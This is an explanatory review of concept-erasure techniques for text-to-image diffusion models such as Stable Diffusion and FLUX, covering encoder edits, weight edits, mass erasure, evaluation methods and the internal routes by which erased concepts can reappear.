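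A small extra network, the discriminator, learns to classify each token's embedding as coming from a concept prompt or an anchor prompt. Training then changes the encoder so that the discriminator can no longer pick out the concept prompts. A second loss term keeps the anchor embeddings close to their original values. Without it, training could make the two kinds of prompt indistinguishable by damaging the embeddings of both.

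Farashah and colleagues prove a bound that motivates this approach:

R_concept ≤ R_anchor + ½ d

R_concept is the chance that a concept prompt produces the concept, and R_anchor is the chance that an anchor prompt does. The distance d runs from 0 to 2 and measures how well the best classifier of a suitable kind can separate concept-prompt embeddings from anchor-prompt embeddings. If anchor prompts produce a cat 1% of the time and d is 0.1, concept prompts produce one at most 6% of the time.

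The bound applies to an average over a given distribution of prompts. Someone who searches for the worst prompt is not sampling from that distribution, so evidence for robustness has to come from experiments.

Farashah and colleagues tested TEA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three existing sets of adversarial prompts, which require no access to the model's weights. NudeNet detected nudity in 92.6% of attempts on the unedited model, 1.1% after TEA and 1.4% after AdvUnlearn. By their estimate, AdvUnlearn takes about 15 hours to train, compared with about five seconds for TEA. TEA's images also matched ordinary captions better. Aligning only the words that named the concept raised the average attack success rate to 11.8%, because the other tokens also carry information about the concept.

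TEA can erase several people at once. After it erased ten celebrities, a face classifier recognized them in fewer than 1% of pictures made from ordinary prompts. A search with access to the weights brought back a recognizable face in 4% of 50 pictures. For 100 celebrities whom the researchers had not erased, the classifier's recognition rate fell from 89.8% to 82.6%.

Pictures can therefore change even when the image network doesn't, because the network now receives different vectors. This also happened when TEA was used to erase Van Gogh's style. On LPIPS, a measure of visible difference between pictures, TEA changed the results for Van Gogh prompts by 0.40 and those for other artists by 0.18. UCE, which edits the image network's cross-attention layers, changed the Van Gogh results by 0.25 and the others by 0.05. TEA removed more of the target style but also disturbed neighboring styles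 more.

### Reusing one encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their edited encoder could be reused by moving it from Stable Diffusion 1.4 into other models without further training. In the closely related version 1.5, the success rate for nudity fell from 95.7% to 16.2%. It fell less in two other downloadable generators, from 83.1% to 43.0% in Protogen and from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper. An edited encoder still helps in a less similar model, but the success rate in one model is a poor guide to the rate in another.

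Reuse also requires the other model to have the same kind of encoder. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that an edited CLIP encoder can be reused only in models that still depend on CLIP. FLUX.1-dev uses both CLIP and T5, Google's text encoder. When Lee and colleagues replaced only its CLIP encoder, NudeNet still found nudity in 38% to 44% of attempts on three sets of adversarial prompts, down from about 88%.

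Farashah and colleagues replaced both encoders with ones they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5. On their hardest prompt set, the share of pictures flagged by NudeNet fell only from 72% to 48%, but many of the flagged pictures showed clothed people. The violation rate measured by LlavaGuard, a model built to assess image safety, fell from 47% to 16%. On the other two sets, that rate was below 1% after the edit.

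The finding of a single point in the encoder has a similar limit. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated causal tracing on more generators. They found a single point again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has one CLIP encoder, but not in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They concluded that a unique point exists only where CLIP is the sole text encoder. This conclusion rests on a handful of models, but it removes the main reason to expect a one-layer edit to work in generators with other encoder setups. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has two CLIP encoders and T5, TEA reduced the average success rate from 42.8% to 7.5%, which suggests that broader training can still work in such generators.

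### What the edit leaves in place

The feature that supporters like most, that the edit leaves the image network intact, also leads to the strongest objection. An intact network can still draw the erased concept when it receives a suitable signal. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes avoidance, which steers a model away from a concept, from removal, which destroys the model's ability to produce it. For the image network, an edit confined to the encoder can achieve only avoidance.

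If a model is downloadable, the simplest way to restore a blocked concept is to put the original text encoder back. Copies of CLIP are easy to find, and a user can install one for the same reason that a developer can install one edited encoder in several models: the encoders are interchangeable. The user doesn't have to search for an adversarial prompt, so the edited encoder's resistance to such prompts gives no protection.

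A user who has the model's weights can also supply an embedding that corresponds to no word. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a method from *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), which learns a new token embedding from example pictures of the erased concept. It recovered Van Gogh's style in 28% of attempts and churches in 36%, compared with 2% and 6% for the search over text. The learned embedding still passes through the edited encoder, so the edit had not blocked every input that can produce the concept. Vectors supplied directly to the image network would skip the encoder.

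Basu and colleagues' tracing experiments suggest that the image network may need little from the text. In one variant, they restored a single early layer of the image network to its activity from a run with the proper caption, then replaced the caption with random noise in all the later cross-attention layers. The object came back in the examples they show. The restored layer carried some information from the text, but the later layers completed the object without any further description. A partly noised picture of a cat could plausibly play a similar role to the restored activity.

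Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their edit does not remove concepts from the image network, and that someone with the weights could retrain the encoder on Van Gogh's paintings to bring the style back. Farashah and colleagues tested their method only against attacks through the model's inputs and left attackers who change the weights for future work.

How much this matters depends on who runs the model. Customers of a hosted service that accepts only text can't do any of this. They also can't use the weights to guide a search, so they would probably succeed less often than the researchers did. For such a service, an encoder edit is a reasonable extra safeguard, since it can weaken a concept even when a prompt filter misses the request. If the service also accepts starting images, the edit covers only the text. In a downloadable model, the edit mainly stops people who use the files without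 modifying them.

Developers can also edit both the text encoder and the image network. Lee and colleagues added their edited encoder to versions of FLUX.1-dev whose image networks had already undergone erasure. On one set of adversarial prompts, the success rate for nudity fell from 41% to 13% with ESD, and from 29% to 3% with EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX. How well the images matched ordinary captions barely changed. Someone who reinstalled the original encoder would still have to get past the edit to the image network.

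## The case for editing the image network's weights

Users of the first Stable Diffusion release could easily switch off its output filter, because the code was public. The developers of version 2.0 tried to prevent explicit output by removing explicit pictures from the training data. That took 150,000 GPU-hours and only partly worked. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

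"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" proposed a method that takes less computation, which is to briefly retrain the finished model's image network so that it stops drawing the concept. The method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name, and it reduced the count for version 1.4 from 796 to 134. The paper argued that this made the model's weights "safe to distribute".

The main attraction of editing the image network's weights is that the edit is harder to remove than other safeguards. A user can switch off a filter or reinstall the original text encoder. Methods such as Safe Latent Diffusion steer the image away from a concept during generation, but Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, point out that a user can disable the steering component. An edit to the image network changes weights that the model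 needs to draw anything, so a user can't just delete it. To undo it, the user has to train the concept back in or obtain the original network. The original is easy to find for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was public before anyone edited it. The argument is therefore strongest for a developer who edits a model before its first release.

Work by Gandikota and colleagues also suggests that the image network is the right place to edit. They compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car when the word was present, while the self-attention layers, in which image positions exchange information, contributed in both cases. Editing the layers that don't read the text might therefore affect a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

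### ESD: training against a name

ESD starts from a goal about which pictures the model should produce. Let P₀(x) be the probability that the original model produces picture x, and let P₀(c | x) be the probability, under the same model, that x matches the concept c. The edited model should produce pictures with probability

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

where η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, and the probability that they match "cat" is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. With η = 1, the edited model should produce the second picture nine times as often as the first.

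A diffusion model doesn't compute these probabilities, so the formula needs translating into noise predictions. Bayes' rule gives P₀(c | x) = P₀(x | c) P₀(c) / P₀(x). Substituting this, taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x removes P₀(c), which doesn't depend on the picture:

∇log P(x) = ∇log P₀(x) − η · (∇log P₀(x | c) − ∇log P₀(x))

At any given noise level, the network's noise prediction is proportional to the matching gradient, with the sign reversed. Each gradient can therefore give way to a prediction from the original model, whose weights are θ₀:

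target = ε_θ₀(z_t, t, ∅) − η · (ε_θ₀(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ₀(z_t, t, ∅))

This is the guidance formula with a negative multiplier, so it subtracts a multiple of the difference the prompt makes. If the original model predicts 0.2 for some number in the latent without the prompt and 0.5 with "cat", the difference is 0.3, and the target with η = 1 is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

Each training step begins with a partly denoised latent, which the model being edited generates from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise twice, once with the name and once without it, and the program combines the two predictions into the target. Training changes the weights θ to reduce

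‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − target‖²

Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times. They didn't need to collect any pictures, because the edited model learns entirely from the original model.

Guidance strengthens the edit when someone uses the model. With a multiplier of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. If the edited model has reached its target and its prediction without a prompt is still 0.2, its guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05. The word "cat" now pushes the picture away from cats about as hard as it used to push toward them.

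The loss contains only one prediction from the edited model, the one it makes when given c. It has no term for the model's prediction with an empty prompt, with "kitten", or with an embedding that corresponds to no word. Those predictions may change too, because they depend on the same weights, but nothing in the loss requires them to move away from cats. The derivation began with the probability that the model produces a cat picture at all, but training enforces the result only for the prompt "cat". For this reason, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, suspected that ESD mainly suppresses a concept when the prompt names it, and they found embeddings far from "Van Gogh" that still brought back his style.

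The choice of layers to train also affects how far the change spreads. The ESD-x version, which trains only the cross-attention layers, removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and left other artists' styles mostly intact. The ESD-u version, which trains all the other layers, also removed features of his style from other artists' pictures. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for erasing artists' styles and ESD-u for erasing nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it.

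*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tested ESD-x on the styles of four modern artists and one animated series. Thirteen people saw five real works by an artist and one more image, then rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that the same artist had made it. Real works by the artist averaged 3.85, and the original model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by a similar artist (3.16). After ESD-x, the imitations averaged 1.12. They averaged 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 with the artist's name in a negative prompt, which steers generation away from it. Thirteen people is a small sample, but the differences are large.

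ESD-u was less precise with objects. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one class of object erased, and checked their pictures with an image classifier. On average, the classifier recognized the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. It recognized the other nine objects in 63.2%, also down from 78.2%, so the edit had damaged concepts it was supposed to leave alone. The model with churches erased still produced a recognizable church in 54.2% of pictures. The edit sometimes removed only a distinctive detail, such as the cross on a church or the ribs of a parachute, and left the rest.

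A larger η erases more of the target concept but also lowers accuracy on ordinary objects more. Erasing nudity with η = 1 reduced nudity by 83% and object accuracy by 7%. With η = 10, nudity fell by 92% and object accuracy by 34%.

### UCE: redirecting a word with a formula

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, a method that requires no training. UCE edits the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a text embedding into a key and a value. It uses a least-squares formula like the one in Diff-QuickFix, the text-encoder edit described above, but also lets the developer list concepts that the edit should protect.

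The developer chooses a set E of embeddings to erase and a set P to preserve. Each erased embedding cᵢ gets an anchor, a harmless concept whose output will replace its own. For "Van Gogh" the anchor might be "art". If W_old is the original matrix and cᵢ* is the anchor's embedding, the new output for cᵢ should be vᵢ* = W_old cᵢ*. The new matrix W minimizes

Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

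The first sum sends each erased concept to its anchor's output, and the second keeps the preserved concepts where they were. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

Σ_E (W cᵢ − vᵢ*) cᵢᵀ + Σ_P (W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ) cⱼᵀ = 0

Moving every term that contains W to one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

W = (Σ_E vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

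The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings cover every direction in the embedding space. A short list doesn't, so Gandikota and colleagues add terms that hold each coordinate direction to its old output. The edit takes less than a minute.

A toy example shows what the formula does. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, outputs have two, and the original matrix, written row by row, is

W_old = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0]]

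Let e₁ = (1, 0, 0) stand for "cat" and e₂ = (0, 1, 0) for "cushion". The matrix sends "cat" to (1, 0) and "cushion" to (0, 1), so a 1 in the first coordinate makes the rest of the network draw a cat. A third input, e₃ = (0, 0, 1), corresponds to no particular word, but the matrix also sends it to (1, 0).

The developer redirects e₁ to the output for "cushion" and preserves e₂ and e₃. In this case the sum inside the inverse is the identity matrix, so the inverse changes nothing, and the columns of the new matrix are simply the three desired outputs:

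W_new = [[0, 0, 1], [1, 1, 0]]

"Cat" now gives (0, 1), the same as "cushion". The edit has met its objective, with both sums at exactly zero. But e₃ still gives (1, 0), and the layers that turn (1, 0) into a cat haven't changed.

Leaving e₃ off the list wouldn't have helped, because the terms that make the inverse possible would still have kept its output unchanged. The developer would have to know about e₃ and redirect it too. A later method, RECE, tries to do roughly this by finding such inputs and repeating the edit. Inputs that partly overlap with "cat" are only partly redirected. For example, the input (0.6, 0, 0.8) used to give (1.4, 0) and now gives (0.8, 0.6), a weaker cat signal mixed with some cushion.

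This is a toy example. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and overlap in complicated ways, and UCE edits the keys and values in many layers at once. The example shows that a perfect edit of a word can leave another route to the same output, but we need experiments to find out whether a real model has such a route.

UCE did better than ESD-u on direct prompts. In the same kind of test with ten objects, the classifier recognized the erased object in 2.6% of pictures on average and the other nine in 79.8%, slightly more than with the original model. UCE did less well on nudity, reducing it by 49% compared with 64% for ESD-u, probably because many of the test prompts don't mention nudity and UCE changes only how the network processes text.

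UCE and ESD-x share this limit with the text-encoder edits. They change weights inside the image network, so a user can't undo them by reinstalling CLIP, but they change only the layers through which text enters.

### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Two other methods don't depend as heavily on the concept's name. The simpler one, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the error in the predicted noise on pictures of the concept, whereas ordinary training reduces that error. The network then gets worse at denoising pictures of the concept, such as cats. The error has no upper limit, and continuing for too long will ruin the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* used 500 generated pictures per concept and stopped after 60 updates, or after 10 for two of the concepts.

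Task vectors take a less direct approach. Pham and colleagues first train the image network to produce more of the concept, using pictures of it with empty captions. They subtract the original weights θ₀ from the new weights θ_ft to get the task vector τ, which is the change that made the model better at the concept. Then they move the original weights in the opposite direction:

τ = θ_ft − θ₀

θ_new = θ₀ − α τ

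If training on cat pictures raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, then τ is 0.03 for that weight. With α = 2, the edited weight is 0.50 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.44. In practice, reversing a change in a neural network's weights often reverses its effect, though this isn't guaranteed. Because the captions are empty, the edit isn't tied to any wording.

Pham and colleagues tested whether this matters on a model small enough to search thoroughly, which drew handwritten digits from "prompts" of eight numbers. They made two versions with the digit 0 erased. They trained the first to draw other digits when the prompt asked for 0, and used a task vector for the second. Then they tried every prompt on a grid with five possible values for each number, 390,625 prompts in all. Some made the first model draw a 0 with very high probability. Even the most effective prompt against the task-vector model was much less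 likely to produce one. Nobody can search Stable Diffusion's prompts this way, so the evidence for large models is less direct.

The difficulty is choosing α. A small value can block the concept's name while leaving other inputs that still produce the concept, and a large one damages unrelated concepts. To choose it, Pham and colleagues find 100 varied embeddings that make the original model draw the concept, then check how many still work as they increase α. They also found that leaving some blocks of the image network unedited could reduce the damage, though which blocks were best to leave depended on the concept.

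### Erasing many concepts at once

A developer may want to block hundreds of artists or celebrities, and side effects that are tolerable for one concept add up. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased increasing numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 while preserving the rest. With 100 erased, the pictures matched ordinary captions almost as well as before, with a CLIP score of 30.1 compared with 31.3. With 500 erased, the score fell to 21.1, and FID (lower is better) rose from 14.5 to 72.4. Even when they erased only ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to avoid noticeable changes to artists in neither group.

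*MACE* (2024), whose name is short for "mass concept erasure", combines a formula with training. It first edits the cross-attention matrices much as UCE does, so that each erased concept gives the output of a substitute. Then it trains a separate LoRA for each concept. A LoRA is a pair of thin matrices whose product gets added to a larger weight matrix, which makes it much smaller than a full set of new weights. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) explains that each LoRA learns to reduce the activity in attention maps where the concept appears. Tu and colleagues, who reuse this step, write the loss as

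‖A ⊙ M‖²

Here A is the attention map for the concept's tokens, M is a mask that is 1 where the concept appears in the picture and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies them position by position. For "a cat on a sofa", training lowers the attention weights between the word "cat" and the image positions the cat occupies. A final formula merges all the LoRAs into one set of weights while limiting interference between them.

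MACE can erase 100 concepts, but it needs a training run for each. Tu and colleagues point out that erasing concepts one at a time can also damage what those concepts share. Celebrities' faces share the features that make them look like people, and Stable Diffusion got worse at drawing "a person" as more celebrities were erased. Tu and colleagues' method groups related concepts, such as macaws and bald eagles under "bird", and trains one LoRA per group. It sets one of the LoRA's two matrices before training and keeps it fixed, so that training can't change the weights in the directions that matter most for drawing birds in general.

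Other researchers have returned to formulas, which are much faster. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes LocoEdit, which applies a formula only to the cross-attention layers that matter most for the concept. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats a UCE-style edit to produce a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes the form of the edit. UCE in effect adds a correction Δ to each matrix W, which can change the columns' lengths, their directions and the angles between them. Sun and colleagues tried three changes to the key and value matrices of a model that was drawing a cat. Halving every weight made almost no difference. Rotating all the columns together by a small amount turned the cat into something else. Rotating each column separately badly damaged the picture. They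 concluded that a concept depends mostly on the columns' directions, and that general picture quality depends on the angles between them.

Their method, OCE, therefore multiplies each matrix by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates (or reflects) all its columns together and preserves their lengths and angles. In its basic form, Q minimizes

‖Q W C₁ − W C\*‖² + ‖Q W C₀ − W C₀‖²  subject to QᵀQ = I

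The columns of C₁ are the embeddings to erase, those of C\* are their anchors, and those of C₀ are the embeddings to preserve. Apart from the restriction on Q, this is UCE's objective, and it also has an exact solution. But one rotation can't send a hundred concepts exactly to a hundred anchors, so when there are many concepts to erase, OCE treats them as a group. It moves the subspace they span away from directions unrelated to the anchors, without giving each concept its own target.

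Sun and colleagues compared several methods by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used a face classifier to check for the erased people in 500 pictures and for 100 other celebrities in another 500.

| Method | Time to edit | Erased people recognized | Other people recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| ESD | 1,800 seconds | 18.8% | 24.2% |
| UCE | 2.1 seconds | 58.7% | 76.8% |
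| MACE | 1,800 seconds | 8.0% | 91.6% |
| OCE | 4.3 seconds | 3.4% | 94.4% |

OCE erased more than MACE, preserved more, and was about 400 times faster. The 4.3 seconds exclude a preparation step of about 3 seconds, which a developer needs to run only once. UCE's trouble came from the number of concepts, since it had worked well in the same comparison with ten celebrities. The classifier then recognized 2.5% of the erased people and 90.9% of the others. The main drawback Sun and colleagues report for OCE's output is that an erased concept may turn into something between concepts instead of a clean example of the anchor.

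### Why the test results were convincing

Most of these results come from the same kind of test. Researchers prompt the edited model with the concept's name, as in "an image of a church", and measure how often a classifier recognizes the concept in the resulting images. They repeat this with concepts they didn't erase. A good edit gives a low rate for the erased concept and a high rate for the others. For styles, which are harder to classify, researchers often use the CLIP score between the picture and the artist's name. They also generate pictures from ordinary captions and use the CLIP score and FID to check for general damage.

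Some papers combine the two recognition rates into one number. If a is the rate for erased concepts and s is the rate for the others, Sun and colleagues report the harmonic mean

H = 2 / (1 / (1 − a) + 1 / s)

For ESD in the table above, 1 − a is 0.812 and s is 0.242. Their ordinary average is 0.53, but their harmonic mean, H, is 0.37. H stays low unless both values are high, so a method can't get a good score by breaking the model.

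There were good reasons to take these tests seriously. They prompt the model with the concept's name, as most users would. The classifier usually comes from outside the erasure method, so the edit wasn't trained to fool it. The results for other concepts show that the model hasn't simply stopped working. Weak methods also fail the tests. Forget-Me-Not, according to *EMMA* (2025), trains the attention to a concept's tokens toward zero. When Sun and colleagues used it to erase five everyday categories, such as cats and airplanes, CLIP still recognized the erased category in about 97% of pictures.

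The pictures from edited models also make erasure look successful. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* points out that a model with "dog" erased, when asked for a dog, typically produces a coherent picture of something else. An ordinary model does much the same when the prompt is a random string of letters. This similarity suggests that "dog" now means nothing to the edited model, although a model that had learned to avoid generating dogs could produce the same pictures.

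Averages can hide large differences between objects. The original Stable Diffusion produced a recognizable cassette player in only 15.6% of attempts, so ESD's reduction to 0.6% is less impressive than its reduction for French horns, from 99.6% to 0.4%. But erasing French horns lowered the recognition rate for the other nine objects from 75.8% to 49.4%.

The same paper tested several methods on ten objects and three artistic styles, which makes them easier to compare:

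| Method | Erased concept recognized | Unrelated concepts recognized |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

This test uses the concept's name, which UCE redirects and ESD trains against, so it checks both methods on the input they were designed to block. By this test, all five methods erase the concept almost completely, and UCE looks best because it does the least damage. When the researchers searched for other inputs, models edited with UCE or ESD-x produced the erased concept far more often than models edited with gradient ascent.

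## How a blocked concept travels by other routes

If an edit blocks the word "cat" and a cat still appears, something else in the model must have carried the concept. Researchers look for these other carriers by changing one part of the model's internal activity and seeing how the picture changes, as in causal tracing. This kind of intervention can show that a part affects the picture, which a map of attention weights can't show by itself. Most of the experiments described here intervened on unedited models, so the claim that the same route brings back a concept after erasure is usually an inference, though a few experiments tested edited models directly.

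### Other words in the prompt

A text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the embedding for one word may also describe another. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, measured how often this happens using 1,053 prompts. They encoded each full prompt, kept the embeddings of a single word or expression, and replaced the rest with embeddings from a padding-only prompt. They then generated an image and used a vision-language model to identify what it showed. Their main results are for FLUX-schnell, a version of FLUX that relies mostly on the T5 encoder.

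Within an expression, one or two tokens usually held the whole meaning. The tokenizer splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was enough. In 89% of cases at least one token could stand in for the expression. When the tokens that couldn't were removed, 98% of the pictures that had been correct stayed correct. Kaplan and colleagues didn't erase anything, but their results suggest that an edit aimed at the wrong token might miss the concept almost entirely.

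To test whether meaning also moves between expressions, researchers compared two pictures for each item, one generated from its embedding in the full prompt and one from the item encoded alone. The embedding for "pool" produced a pool table when it came from "a pool by a table", but a swimming pool when "chair" replaced "table". Meaning moved between expressions in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, about 11%. The share fell to 6.5% without pairs that naturally belong together, such as "old" and "man". Both figures are approximate, because the vision-language model's judgments matched people's on only 81% of the pairs that people checked.

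Most items stay isolated. In "a green dog", for example, the embedding for "dog" contained nothing visibly green. But a concept has more chances to leak in a long prompt. If each pair of items had an independent 11% chance of leaking, a concept named alongside four other items would reach at least one of them more than a third of the time. The rate per pair also depends on the encoder. It was 17% in SANA, a generator whose encoder, Gemma, passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

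Kaplan and colleagues confirmed that such leaks can change the final picture. They collected 110 prompts that models tend to misread, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium", where the model may draw baseball bats. Replacing the contaminated embedding with one encoded without the misleading context reduced the misreadings from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell. The 94% doesn't measure how often ordinary prompts are misread, because the researchers kept only prompts that people found clear but a model had misread.

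### The end marker

CLIP distributes meaning differently. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, 55% of expressions had no token that could produce them alone, compared with 11% in FLUX-schnell. The end marker held most of the information instead. Kaplan and colleagues found that the end marker alone produced a picture matching the whole prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for all the embeddings together. *Padding Tone* reports a similar result for Stable Diffusion 2, with CLIP scores of 0.31 for the end marker alone and 0.33 for the full set.

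Both a concept's own word and the end markers can therefore carry it at once. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, tested the two separately with the prompt "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion usually draws glasses anyway. The glasses stayed when they set only the embedding for "glasses" to zero, and also when they set only the end markers to zero, all of them at once. The glasses disappeared only when they set both to zero, which often changed other parts of the image. The paper illustrates this with a few pictures and gives no count, but the result explains how an edit can remove everything the word contributes without removing the object.

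The clearest evidence from edited models comes from *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which applied a formula like UCE's to the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and varied which embeddings the formula redirected. Before any edit, NudeNet flagged 34.7% of pictures from 931 user prompts. Redirecting only the keywords lowered this to 22.8%, while redirecting only the first end marker lowered it to 5.1%. On four sets of adversarial prompts, the average was 53.1% after the keyword edit and 9.8% after the end-marker edit. Redirecting both was no better than redirecting the end marker alone.

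Part of that gap arises because many of the prompts suggest nudity without naming it, so a keyword edit has little to act on. The gap might be smaller for a concept like cats, which people usually ask for by name. But the experiment shows that the end marker can carry a concept past an edit to its keywords. Some newer methods account for this. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) trains the edit on the end marker as well as on each of the concept's tokens. *Z-Erase* (2026) likewise found that blocking attention to a single token can erase a concept from one prompt but is brittle when the wording varies.

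The same mixing makes it harder to protect other concepts. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes an edit that should, in theory, leave unrelated embeddings unchanged. Their outputs still shift slightly, which the paper attributes to CLIP having already mixed in information from neighboring words.

### Tokens with no meaning of their own

A model can also put information in the padding. Besides the earlier test, in which researchers blanked the padding, *Padding Tone* reports one in which they blanked the words to see what the padding alone could produce.

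In Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, padding alone produced almost nothing related to the prompt. Their developers froze the text encoder while training the image network, so the encoder never learned to put useful information in the padding. In the two models with encoders trained for image generation, padding alone produced recognizable versions of the prompt. For one of them, LLaMA-UNet, these images were closer to the originals than images made from the words alone. The information was concentrated near the words. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17. If a developer erased "cat" from such a model by changing only the word's embedding, the padding could presumably still lead the model to generate a cat.

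FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 also have frozen encoders, and their padding starts out nearly empty. But they use joint attention, so the image network rewrites the text vectors as it works and can store information in the padding along the way. To test this, *Padding Tone* replaced vectors before every attention block at every denoising step. The published measurements are for FLUX:

| What the image network could use | Similarity to the ordinary picture | Match with the prompt |
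|---|---|---|
| Words and padding | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Words only | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Padding only | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The padding had clearly acquired information about the picture, though it seems to have been more about appearance than content. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cozy living room, padding alone produced a cozy picture that didn't fit the description well. Output from the words alone matched the prompt as well as output from the full input, so the named object didn't depend on the padding.

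In Qwen-Image, tokens of this kind do hold information about the object. Its text encoder is a language model that wraps each prompt in a fixed chat template, and five template tokens at the end of the sequence go on to the image network. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested whether these tokens already described the prompt when they left the encoder. They averaged the template tokens from 100 prompts and substituted the average for those in 40 others. The pictures barely changed (median similarity 0.99), so the tokens contained very little about the object at that stage.

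According to Li and colleagues, the template tokens acquire the object's identity inside the image network. The first block transfers the prompt's meaning into the image latent, and in the second block the template tokens pick up the identity from the latent. Deeper layers then draw on the template tokens more than on the words. With the prompt "An apple", 23% of the attention from image positions went to the template and 2% to the words. Li and colleagues also masked and transplanted internal activity, which supports their claim that the template tokens help maintain the object rather than merely attract attention.

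Whether the same thing happens in an erased model remains to be shown. If it does, an edit to how the deeper layers respond to "apple" would come too late, because information about the apple would already be in the latent and the template tokens. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports unusually large vectors in the text sequences of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. These vectors may store information in a similar way, but the evidence is only observational.

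### Related concepts

A user can also ask for the concept in different words. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of ordinary prompts to test this in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, such as vehicles and food. Each object appears by itself and with every combination of size, color and material, using three options for each attribute or leaving it out. This makes 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt and checked them with CLIP and three vision-language models.

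The tests covered six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including SPM, which trains a small adapter for the image network. The table gives CLIP's classifications. The last column uses prompts that name the erased object with an attribute and then a second object, and shows how often the second object took on that attribute.

| Method | Erased object drawn, across its 64 prompts | Vehicles drawn after erasing "vehicle" | Kitchen items drawn after erasing "kitchen" | Second object takes the attribute |
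|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 95.7% | 94.5% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 94.2% | 63.1% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 95.4% | 62.3% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 91.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 94.8% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 94.0% | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 93.2% | 64.9% | 60.0% |

Adding an attribute to the prompt was sometimes enough to bring an erased object back. In one example, every method erased "bird", but all the edited models still drew one when asked for a "red bird". Results also varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. After MACE erased "teddy bear", the model still drew one for 77% of the prompts used to test that object.

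Erasing a broad category hardly affected its members. For seven of the eleven categories, the category still appeared in more than 80% of pictures with every method the researchers used. Models with "food" erased still drew a large pizza, and models with "vehicle" erased still drew bicycles. Saha and colleagues found that erasure grew weaker as a prompt's embedding became less similar to the target's, which is consistent with the earlier matrix example.

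A developer who erases the word "vehicle" hasn't asked the method to remove bicycles, so the obvious remedy is to list the narrower terms as well. Saha and colleagues tried something similar by erasing an object together with all 63 of its described variants. The models still drew teddy bears when they erased the variants all at once, but none did in the examples shown when they erased them one after another. Covering more inputs can therefore close this route, at least for an object whose variants can be listed.

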